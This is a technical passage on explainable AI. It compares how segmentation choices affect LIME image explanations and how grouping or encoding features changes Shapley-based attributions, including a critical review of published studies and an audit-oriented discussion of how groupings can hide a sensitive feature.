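*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes four segmentation algorithms that work with LIME. All four group pixels by simple visual properties, without information about what the image shows.

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. It links each point to a nearby point in a denser area, and pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a segment. Users cannot set the number or size of the segments directly.

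SLIC uses the same five dimensions but starts from a chosen number of centres on a regular grid. Each pixel joins the centre with the smallest distance

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in the image and $S$ the spacing of the grid. SLIC then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the process. A large $m$ gives compact segments of similar size, and a small $m$ lets them follow the colours more closely. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 49 centres, $S$ is 32, so the segments are roughly 32 pixels wide however large or small the object is.

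Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which XRAI runs at several scales, compares neighbouring pixels and groups them so that differences are small within a segment and large between adjacent segments. The resulting segments vary greatly in size and shape. Compact-Watershed treats the strength of the colour change at each pixel as a height and floods this landscape from a set of markers. Segment boundaries form where the floods meet, usually along an edge in the image. The compact version also takes the distance from the marker into account, so its segments are small and even.

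Segment Anything (SAM) is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks. It learned from a large collection of images to outline objects and their parts, so it can put a whole car in one segment even if its windows and doors are different colours. Its segments can be nested and can leave some of the image uncovered.

### Agreement with areas that people marked

Schallner and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations matched the evidence that a person would point to. They trained a ResNet50 network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, with a test accuracy of 96.4%. They selected 100 test images of infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. They then compared the marked area with LIME's top segment in the 85 images that the network classified correctly, using the Jaccard coefficient (the shared area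 divided by the combined area).

| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

The default Quickshift segments overlapped least with the marked areas, and Compact-Watershed's overlapped most. But Schallner and colleagues had tuned every algorithm except the default Quickshift to maximise this overlap. Tuning alone raised Quickshift's overlap by 0.37, four times its remaining gap to Compact-Watershed. If they tuned on the same 85 images, the values are also somewhat optimistic.

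The network was the same in every row, so the differences come from the segments. A segment of 800 pixels that contains a whole parasite of 200 pixels has an overlap of only 0.25, even if LIME correctly ranks it first. Compact-Watershed's small, even segments suit small parasites, and Schallner and colleagues expect it to do worse on large, uneven features. They also began a study of stressed tobacco plants, but abandoned it because the classifier reached only 50% accuracy on test images.

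High agreement shows that an explanation directs the reader to the right place. In the malaria images, it is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because an accurate network has to use something that distinguishes infected cells, and the parasite is the obvious candidate. High agreement does not show that the network uses the whole marked area, or which property of that area it responds to.

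An explanation with low agreement can still be correct, as in the earlier example of a model that relies on the snow behind an animal. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained such a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the image contained snow or a light background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without and then with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

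### Segmentation compared with LIME's other settings

Segmentation is one of several choices in LIME. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compares the effects of these choices by testing more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. Its measure uses two perturbation curves, one that hides the least important pixels first and another that hides the most important first. The score is the average output on the first curve minus the average on the second, so higher is better.

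Replacing a regular 7-by-7 grid with about 49 SLIC segments raised LIME's score from 15.0% to 17.4%. KernelSHAP, which uses LIME's regression with Shapley weights, rose from 14.6% to 17.5%. With SLIC segments, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and Prediction Difference Analysis all scored between 17.1% and 18.0%, so the choice among these methods made less difference than the choice of segments.

Smoothing helped too. Pihlgren and Främling hid segments with soft edges, and then gave each pixel a weighted average of the scores of the segments around it:

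$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s(p)}{\sum_s M_s(p)}$$

Here $w_s$ is the score of segment $s$, and $M_s(p)$ is how strongly hiding that segment affects pixel $p$. A pixel on the border between segments with scores of 0.48 and 0 gets 0.24 if hiding either segment affects it equally. This weighting raised LIME's score to 18.2% with SLIC and from 15.0% to 16.8% with the grid. It reduces errors near a border, but pixels in the middle of a large segment still get almost that segment's full score, whether or not they belong to the object.

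The number of altered copies had a much larger effect than either. With random hiding, LIME scored 6.8% on 50 copies, 24.1% on 400 and 25.8% on several thousand. A linear model with 49 segments and a constant has 50 unknowns, so 50 copies are barely enough to fit it. Finer segmentations therefore need more copies, and comparing segmentations on the same number of copies puts the finer ones at a disadvantage. Pihlgren and Främling also caution that nobody knows whether explanations that score higher on this measure are more useful to people.

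### Segments from foundation models

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, used SAM to give LIME segments that match recognisable objects. Their method, DSEG-LIME, runs SAM from a 32 by 32 grid of points and removes segments smaller than 500 pixels. It arranges the rest in a tree, placing a segment below another that contains most of it. The largest segments are at the top of the tree. The method adds each uncovered part of the image to the nearest of these, and LIME scores only them. Users who want more detail can run a second round, which splits the most important segments into their parts and scores those.

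Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four older algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the network EfficientNetB4. They adjusted the older algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments and used 256 copies per image. The first two rows count images out of 100, and the last row gives the average rating from a separate user study.

| Measure | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
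|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted segments alone keep the prediction | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Hiding the highlighted segments changes the prediction | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Relative size of the highlighted area | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average user rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

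SAM's advantage is clearest in the second row, where hiding its highlighted segments changed the prediction for 72 images, against 39 for SLIC. That lead of 33 images was on EfficientNetB4. The lead was 16 on ResNet-101, 8 on a vision transformer and 3 on ConvNext, a newer convolutional network. SAM did worse than SLIC and Watershed in incremental deletion, which hides the segments one by one in order of importance, but with three modified versions of LIME it had the best results on this test, between 0.44 and 0.50.

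Part of SAM's lead may come from the size of its segments. Hiding an entire animal removes any evidence on it, so the prediction is likely to change even if the network used only the ears. An experiment with DETR, an object-detection network that can also segment images, supports this interpretation. Knab and colleagues found that DETR's segments often did not match recognisable concepts, but hiding them changed the prediction for 34 of 50 images, compared with 21 for SLIC. DETR's highlighted areas were more than twice as large as SLIC's (0.34 compared with 0.15).

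Splitting SAM's segments into parts also removed much of the advantage. In the second round, hiding the highlighted segments changed the prediction for 45 images instead of 72. Showing only the highlighted segments preserved the prediction for 63 images instead of 77, which was fewer than with SLIC.

Another method, Explain Any Concept, combines SAM with Shapley values. In the same researchers' test on 50 images, hiding the regions in its explanation changed the model's prediction for 38 images, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME, but the method took about 40 times as long. It also needs access to the network's internal representations, so it does not work with every model.

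The user study gave the most one-sided result. The 87 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated explanations of 20 images and put SAM's first in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons (60%). They judged how well each explanation fitted the predicted class and their own intuition. They could not know which pixels the network had used, so the ratings measure how easy the explanations are to read and accept. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works.

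### Pages of text

Scanned documents are harder to segment by colour than photographs. A change of colour in a photograph often marks the border of an object, but the strongest changes on a page of black text are the outlines of the letters, while the useful structure consists of columns, tables, headings and blank space. Quickshift and SLIC therefore cut through blocks of text or join a short line to the paper around it. They can also produce many irregular segments, each with a small effect that LIME has to estimate from the same number of copies. When LIME blacks out a random selection of these segments, the page no longer looks like a real document.

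*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured how the choice of segments affects explanations of a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into 16 types. The researchers explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. As alternatives to colour-based segments, they used text boxes from optical character recognition (OCR), regular grids, and combinations of the two. The table gives some of their results. Stability is the rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same page. Fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that LIME's linear model accounts for.

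| Segmentation | Stability | Fit | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
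| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores and were much more stable than Quickshift or SLIC. But the 4×4 grid, which takes no account of the text, gave the most stable explanations, and text boxes with a 30×10 grid were less stable than SLIC. Stability also fell as the number of segments rose, so the study does not separate the benefit of following the layout from that of having fewer segments.

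The insertion scores are also hard to compare. Adding a single background segment to the text boxes lowered the score from 0.764 to 0.179, although the boxes stayed the same. This is probably because the rest of the page remains visible in every copy when only the text boxes are segments. When the background is also a segment, the insertion test starts from an entirely black page, and the network may not recognise the page from the restored text alone.

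The best fit was 0.571, which leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained. SLIC's fit was 0.218, which is low enough to make its scores doubtful.

A check for a known flaw in the dataset gives better evidence for text boxes. Many of the pages carry identification codes specific to a document type, and earlier research found that networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions. The researchers examined 60 pages and found 15 on which LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. LIME with SLIC placed the code among its top five segments on only 5 of those 15. An analyst who looked only at the top five SLIC segments would have missed the code on the other 10, where its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71.

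According to the study, SLIC merges the code with the surrounding background, which dilutes the code's importance. But LIME hides a segment as a whole, so blank paper does not by itself lower the score of a segment that contains the entire code. SLIC may do more harm by splitting the code across several segments. Some of the low ranks may also be noise, because the fit is so poor. The comparison is also one-sided because it started from pages where the code was found using text boxes, without a search for pages where it was found only using SLIC.

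### Hand-drawn segments

A person can draw the segment borders when no algorithm finds suitable ones. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built *LIMEcraft* for this after LIME had given them poor segments on medical images. They found that automatic segmentation fails when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, and when a pattern such as zebra stripes breaks up an object. The user outlines an area or uploads a mask, and the tool divides the inside and the outside separately with k-means clustering, so no segment crosses the outline. The user can choose smaller segments inside the outline for more detail.

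LIMEcraft also lets users change the selected area's colour, shape or position and see how the prediction responds. This helps because an explanation by location can show that a skin lesion matters but not whether its colour or its outline does. Hryniewska and colleagues tested the tool on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes with 64.6% accuracy. For one image, the network gave a 54.79% probability to a melanocytic naevus, an ordinary mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, it gave 99.80% to a benign keratosis-like lesion. After they enlarged the lesion, melanoma became the most likely class, at 52.86%. Removing hair from the image also made melanoma the most likely class and lowered the probability of a mole to 33.54%.

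The hair result is worrying because hair should not affect the diagnosis, although the edit itself may have left traces in the image. These results come from a single image, and Hryniewska and colleagues leave a specialist to decide which changes ought to affect a prediction. A drawn outline also depends on what the person drawing it already suspects. If they outline only the lesion, the clustering algorithm divides everything else, including any ruler or pen mark beside it.

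### Readable segments can hide the evidence

Dividing an image into objects assumes that a network uses the same units as people do. When it uses a smaller part or a texture, the explanation can look convincing and still miss the reason for the prediction. Knab and colleagues give the example of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 classified as a zebra with a probability of 0.17. DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal in the first round and picked out the striped areas only in the second. The first explanation would have looked much the same for a network that relied on the animal's shape, head or legs.

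Preparing the segments can also hide evidence. DSEG-LIME sets a minimum segment size of 500 pixels, so a small watermark or code of 22 by 22 pixels (484 in total) could end up in a larger segment. Parts of the background that SAM leaves uncovered join the nearest segment, which may be the animal. If the network relied on such a strip of background, LIME would attribute the prediction to the animal.

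Segments that match meaningful units can still reveal a shortcut, as the document codes show. OCR gave each code its own box, so LIME could score it separately. If the network had relied on a stamp without readable text or a dark scanning margin, LIME would have missed it because no text box would have covered it. Segments can reveal a piece of evidence only if they separate it from everything else the network might be using, and nobody knows in advance what that evidence is. Running LIME on the same image with both object-shaped segments and finer ones is a simple check, provided the finer run uses enough copies.

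*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) argues that an explanation should show why the network chose one class and not another, so the segments should depend on which classes the user wants to compare. LIME's colour-based segments are the same for every comparison. The paper's method, CLEAR Image, uses a generative network to produce a similar image of the contrasting class, and the differences between the two images guide the segmentation. For the horse-zebra cross, the contrast image would ideally be an ordinary horse that differs only in lacking stripes, so the stripes would get their own segments. But the segments would also depend on the generative network, which might change the legs or the background.

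## Grouping columns in tabular data

XRAI and LIME build image regions from neighbouring pixels, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary. Moving the income column next to the age column doesn't change the information in the table. Analysts therefore usually group columns that are related in meaning, are statistically dependent, or together encode one variable.

### Which columns belong together

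Jullum and colleagues illustrate grouping by meaning with a model that predicts house prices. Its columns could form groups that describe the house itself (floor area, number of rooms, year of construction), its luxuries, its location, its surroundings (crime, noise, air pollution) and its earlier sales. Grouping also helps when analysts have derived many columns from a few sources, because the reader can see how much each source contributed.

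Groups based on meaning sometimes overlap. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained models that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity. One gene can belong to several biological pathways, so they summed the gene scores in each pathway, then rescaled the totals to avoid counting such genes more than once. They showed the contribution of genes that belonged to no pathway as a remainder.

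Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, let the data determine the groups. They measure dependence with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two columns on every pair of rows. The columns agree on a pair if both rise or both fall from one row to the other, and disagree if one rises while the other falls. $\tau$ is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The distance between columns $j$ and $k$ is then

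$$D_{jk} = 1 - |\tau_{jk}|$$

Five rows make ten pairs. If two columns order eight of the pairs the same way and the other two in opposite ways, $\tau$ is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. The distance is 0 both for columns that always move together and for columns that always move in opposite directions.

The clustering starts with every column on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their least similar columns, one from each, so a column that resembles only one member of a cluster joins late. Aas and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. They obtained 12 groups and added up the Shapley values in each. They clustered the columns once, on the training data, so that every customer's explanation would use the same groups. The number of groups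 depends on a tuning parameter, which they set to 0.1 instead of the default of 1.

Kendall's $\tau$ misses some forms of dependence. If a column $x$ is spread evenly around zero and another column contains $x^2$, the first completely determines the second, but $\tau$ is close to 0. The clustering will therefore tend to put the two columns in different groups.

Grouping dependent columns can reveal importance that is easy to miss when each column is scored separately. Aas and colleagues point out that correlated features may each rank outside the top ten even though their combined score belongs in it. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that used 1,714 features to predict which stroke patients would have a poor outcome at discharge. Ten of the features rated how well patients managed daily activities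 on admission. Added together, they became the second most important feature, about level with the total score for stroke severity.

Nohara and colleagues write that the effect of two features on the outcome is the sum of their separate Shapley values. This is true by definition when the pair is scored by adding those values, but a score computed for the two features jointly can differ from the sum.

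### groupShapley

groupShapley, the method of Jullum and colleagues, computes joint scores by applying the Shapley formula to groups instead of single features. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all $G$ groups, with every column in exactly one of them. The score of group $\mathcal{G}_i$ is

$$\phi_{\mathcal{G}_i} = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{\mathcal{G}_i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{\mathcal{G}_i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

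where $|T|$ counts groups, not columns, and $v(T)$ is the model's expected output given the values of all the columns in $T$. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

Putting 50 columns into five groups reduces the number of terms in each score from $2^{49}$ to $2^4$, a factor of $2^{45}$. Adding up single-column scores within each group doesn't give this reduction, because it requires computing all 50 scores first.

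Each term still needs an estimate of the expected output, and a poor estimate can reverse an explanation. For one bank customer, Aas and colleagues found that one group of columns raised the predicted risk of default the most when their estimate accounted for dependence between features. The same group lowered the risk the most when they assumed the features were independent, as the standard method does.

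Jullum and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the joint and summed scores are equal if the model is a sum of functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent. Each group's score is then its function's output minus that function's average output. The equality holds even if features within a group interact or depend on each other. Real data rarely meet both conditions, but the scores can also agree without them.

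### Three features and two groups

The earlier product of three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows why the scores differ when an interaction crosses a group boundary. The output changes only when the last feature is added, and each feature is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓. With $a$ and $b$ in one group, only two orders remain, and $c$ is last in one of them. Its score rises to ½, although the model and the input are the same and $c$ is still on its own, and the pair gets ½ instead of ⅔.

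Any function $v$ is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing interactions, so a general rule follows. If an interaction involves $t$ features spread over $k$ groups, groupShapley gives each of those groups a share of $1/k$. The summed score gives a group that contains $m$ of those features a share of $m/t$. The two shares are equal for every group only if the $k$ groups each contain the same number of the $t$ features.

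A reader may still want separate scores for $a$ and $b$. The Owen value provides them by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. Here, those orders are $abc$, $bac$, $cab$ and $cba$. Feature $c$ comes last in two of the four, and $a$ and $b$ each come last in one.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Total for $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, single features | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
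| groupShapley | – | – | ½ | ½ |
| Owen value | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ |

The Owen value splits the score that groupShapley gives the pair. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that Owen values still add up to the whole output, and that they are ordinary Shapley values if every group contains a single feature. They take more computation than groupShapley but far less than single scores. For 50 features in five groups of ten, each Owen value has $2^4 \times 2^9$ terms, or 8,192. PartitionSHAP applies the same idea to groups nested inside larger groups. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) concentrates on groupShapley-style and Owen-style scores, and sets summed scores aside because their calculation ignores the groups.

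### Columns that encode one category

Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical column with a column of zeros and ones for each category. A column for smoking, for example, becomes "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, point out that an explanation may then count the same fact twice. It may attribute a low predicted risk of lung cancer both to "smoker = yes" being 0 and to "smoker = no" being 1. In their own experiments, they measure the total effect of race by adding up the scores of its encoded columns.

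*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it "a common misconception" that summing the Shapley values of the encoded columns recovers the Shapley value of the original column. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for older smokers and 0 for everyone else, and the baseline is a young non-smoker. With the original columns, age and smoking each score ½ for an older smoker. Now suppose a model trained on the encoded columns outputs 1 only when the person is older, "smoker = yes" is 1 and "smoker = no" is 0. All three columns have to change from their baseline values, so each scores ⅓, and the total for smoking is ⅔ instead of ½.

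If another model checks only age and "smoker = yes", the total for smoking is ½. The two models agree on every possible person, but their summed scores differ because the calculation also changes the encoded columns separately. It therefore evaluates the models on inputs where a person is both a smoker and a non-smoker, or neither.

A joint score avoids these impossible cases because all the encoded columns change together. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that the joint score of the encoded columns equals the Shapley value of the original column, while the sum of their separate scores generally does not. The Owen values of the two smoking columns, ¼ each, also add up to the correct ½. Groups of this kind have a correct score because they encode an original column, whereas a group such as "luxuries" has no original column to compare with.

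### What the simulations found

Dependence between features can make the joint score differ from the summed score even if the model has no interactions. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are exact copies and the model uses only $c$. Knowing any one of them determines the output, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Each scores ⅓, and the pair $\{a,b\}$ has a summed score of ⅔ but a joint score of ½. If absent features were instead replaced with fixed baseline values, $c$ would get all the credit.

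Jullum and colleagues measured the difference between the two scores on simulated data with ten normally distributed features. They split the features into either three groups (of four, four and two features) or five pairs, and varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9. For linear models, the difference grew with the correlation. Adding products of two features from different groups did not increase the difference. They then fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The difference stayed small when the correlation between groups was small, which fits the theorem.

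Their result for a nonlinear model is harder to accept. Besides a cosine of each feature, this model contains interactions of the form

$$h(a,b) = ab + ab^2 + a^2b$$

where $a$ and $b$ always belong to different groups. Jullum and colleagues report a large difference between the scores even for independent features. But the exact difference must be zero. With independent features, the interaction in each $h$ involves two features in two groups, so both scores give each group half of it. The parts that depend on only one feature go entirely to that feature's group under both scores.

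Monte Carlo error is the most obvious possible cause, since Jullum and colleagues estimated each expected output from 1,000 random draws. They scaled every model to a standard deviation of 1, so the typical error of each estimate is at most about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. This explains why even the models that satisfy both conditions show a small difference, but it does not easily explain why the nonlinear model stands out, because the same limit applies to every model. The nonlinear model may stand out because the squares in $h$ can produce extreme outputs, and therefore much larger errors in a few cases, or because the code does not match the printed formulas. Jullum and colleagues show the differences only in box plots with a logarithmic scale, which makes small errors look more prominent.

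Whatever its cause, this result is not evidence that interactions between pairs of features make the two scores differ. Interactions among three features can, as they did for $a$, $b$ and $c$, but none of the simulated models includes such an interaction.

### An example from car insurance

Jullum and colleagues also applied groupShapley to a dataset of 10,302 car insurance records with 23 features. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether a customer had made a claim. They divided the features into personal information (such as age, income and distance to work), track record (such as earlier claims and traffic offences) and car information. The average predicted probability of a claim was 27.3%.

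Jullum and colleagues explained the predictions for four customers. For a 37-year-old father with ten penalty points and a revoked licence, the track record raised the predicted probability significantly. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered it, while the track record and, to some extent, the car raised it. These explanations are easy to understand, but the team did not test them against the model or compare them with other groupings.

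Broad groups also leave readers guessing which features matter. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the probability most, which Jullum and colleagues find unsurprising given her 27-mile journey to work and two young drivers in the family. But another customer drove 42 miles to work, and her personal information lowered the probability. Distance may still have raised the probability for both customers, with other features outweighing it for the second. Readers can't tell from a single score for the group, but Owen values within the group would at least show how much distance contributed.

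### Importance over a whole dataset

Group scores can also describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset instead of one prediction. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, measure how much a model's error rises without the information in a group. In the permutation form, they shuffle the group's columns among the rows and leave the trained model unchanged:

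$$\mathrm{GPFI}_G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(\tilde{X}_G, X_{-G}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

Here $L$ measures the error, $\tilde{X}_G$ is the shuffled columns, $X_{-G}$ the remaining columns and $Y$ the correct answers. Au and colleagues shuffle all the columns of a group together, which preserves the dependence between them. Shuffling height and weight separately could produce a person two metres tall who weighs 20 kilograms. Shuffling them together prevents this, but it could still give an adult's height and weight to a three-year-old if age belongs to another group. The model's errors on such rows are weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

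The leave-out form retrains the model without the columns, and can give a very different result from the permutation form. Suppose two columns are copies and the trained model uses only one of them. Shuffling that column raises the error, but a model retrained without it can use the copy and do just as well. The permutation form measures how much the trained model relies on the columns, while the leave-out form measures what they add to the information in the rest of the table. If both copies are in the same group, both forms can detect the group's importance.

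*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives a mathematical version of this problem. Let $Y = \beta X_1$ plus noise, where $X_1$ has a variance of 1, and let the table contain $d$ identical copies of $X_1$, including the original. Leaving out $X_1$ alone does not increase the mean squared error, so its importance is 0. Its Shapley importance is $\beta^2/d$, which is close to 0 when there are many copies. Leaving out the whole group of copies increases the error by $\beta^2$, the full effect of $X_1$.

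Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest growing a group around the column of interest. They add the column most correlated with the group, recompute the group's leave-out importance, and repeat until the group contains every column. Without normalisation, this importance can never fall as the group grows. A sharp rise may mean that correlated columns were hiding the importance of the original column, or that the new column matters in its own right.

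A group's importance also depends on how one combines the scores of its members. Nohara and colleagues measure the importance of a feature by the variance of its Shapley values across patients, so for two features

$$\mathrm{IMP}(\{i,k\}) = \mathrm{IMP}(i) + \mathrm{IMP}(k) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, \phi_k)$$

If each feature in a pair has an importance of 0.04, the pair has an importance of 0.16 when the two features' scores are the same for every patient, and 0 when their scores always cancel.

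*GRASP* (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026) instead scores a group by the mean importance of its members. If ten copies of a column share a total importance of 1, their group score is 0.1, so the mean does not restore the importance divided among the copies. The mean resembles XRAI's score per pixel, which also falls when a segment includes unimportant pixels.

Luo and colleagues use these averages to select features for predicting mortality, not to explain predictions. Groups with higher averages get a smaller penalty in a regression that keeps or drops each group as a whole. Their method selected 23 features, compared with 43 to 59 for three other methods, and its predictions were about as accurate on most measures. The experiments do not separate the benefit of grouping from the benefit of the penalty.

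Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, score groups of correlated columns without running the model again. Their method, BlockCIR, needs only the table and the model's existing outputs. For row $i$ and column $j$, it multiplies the column's deviation from a typical value by the output's deviation, which gives a term $p_{ij}$. The score of group $G$ is

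$$\mathrm{CIR}(G) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \in G} p_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_{j \in G} |p_{ij}|}\right)$$

The score is near 1 if the columns rise and fall with the output, near 0 if they move in the opposite direction, and ½ if there is no overall tendency. Adding an exact copy of every column in a group leaves the score unchanged, which is useful for redundant data. But a column the model ignores can still score high if it is correlated with one the model uses.

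Sengupta and colleagues also give a second formula that they call equivalent. It measures the share of the total size of all terms that comes from rows where the group's terms have a positive sum. The two formulas agree for a single column but not for groups with mixed signs. If a group of two columns has terms of 3 and −1 in a single row, the formula above gives 0.75, while the second gives 1. Sengupta and colleagues tested their scores by comparing rankings with those of other methods and did not test them by perturbing the input, so their results are weak evidence of faithfulness.

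### Making a column look unimportant

A company can also use the freedom to choose groups and encodings to hide the role of a sensitive column. Hwang and colleagues showed this by replacing exact ages with age ranges in the data used for the explanation, while leaving the model unchanged. In their hypothetical example, a bank rejects a loan application from Ann, who is 30 and unusually young for a customer of the bank. Age appears important if the explanation uses her exact age, but much less important if it records only that she is under 50, like most of the customers.

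They found the same effect in a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, dividing age into 12 equal ranges and using each range's median lowered age from first to fifth place in importance. Across their experiments, age often fell three to five places when it had ranked first, and its rank sometimes changed by as much as 20 places. They could also reduce the importance of race to almost zero by merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category.

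Hwang and colleagues then automated the manipulation by searching for age ranges that make age look unimportant. These ranges generally hid age's importance better than equal ranges did, with little effect on predictions. An auditor might not notice the manipulation, because dividing ages into ranges is a normal step in data analysis.

The grouping of whole columns can also hide a column's influence. Suppose the output is 1 only if a protected column and nine others all have certain values. The protected column scores 0.1 if all ten columns are separate, but 0.5 if the other nine are grouped together. A company that wanted to hide the protected column would therefore keep the other nine separate. It could also group the protected column with one whose score offsets it. For example, if age scores −0.2 and income scores 0.2, a group of the two has a summed score of zero.

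Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and that computing several explanations with different groups may help. For an audit, it would be safer to fix the groups before anyone sees the scores, and to require Owen values for any group that contains a protected column. Neither measure helps if someone has already merged race categories or replaced exact ages with ranges, so the auditor also needs the original columns.

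## Limits of single-feature scores and models that learn their groups

Most of the methods so far took their candidate groups from a person, a segmentation algorithm or the correlations in a table. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to propose the groups. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for using groups. For some very simple functions, no set of single-feature scores correctly predicts what happens when features are added to the input.

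### Insertion error

Suppose an explanation consists of groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$ with scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$. Start from an input of zeros and restore only the features in a set $S$, which gives the input $x_S$. The insertion error for $S$ is the gap between the actual change in the output and the change that the scores predict:

$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|\, f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Bigr|$$

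A group's score counts toward the predicted change only if all the group's features are in $S$, the set of restored features. If every group is a single feature, the predicted change is the sum of the scores of the features in $S$. The total insertion error is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual changes over all $2^d$ possible sets.

The smallest interesting case has three features. Let $f = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ and let the input be (1, 1, 1). For every set of restored features, the table compares the output of $f$ with the predictions of three explanations.

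| Restored features | Output | Scores 0, 1, 0 | Scores ½, 1, ½ | Groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, scoring 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| all | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total error** | | **2** | **4** | **0** |

Feature 2 alone adds nothing, and features 1 and 3 together add nothing, but all three together add 2. Whatever the single-feature scores are, their errors on these three sets therefore add up to at least 2.

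The Shapley values and the IG scores are both ½, 1 and ½. They satisfy completeness, but their total error is twice the minimum. The scores 0, 1 and 0 reach the minimum, even though removing feature 1 or feature 3 halves the output. A low insertion error therefore does not guarantee a good explanation.

You and colleagues study the same function with more features. They divide $d$ features into three sets of equal size, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and let

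$$f(x) = \prod_{i \in A \cup B} x_i + \prod_{i \in B \cup C} x_i$$

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the total insertion error of any single-feature scores. The bound is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple formula. They computed it for up to 20 features and conjecture from the results that it grows exponentially. (They describe the features in each product as correlated, but the theorem doesn't depend on how features vary together in the data. It is about interactions.)

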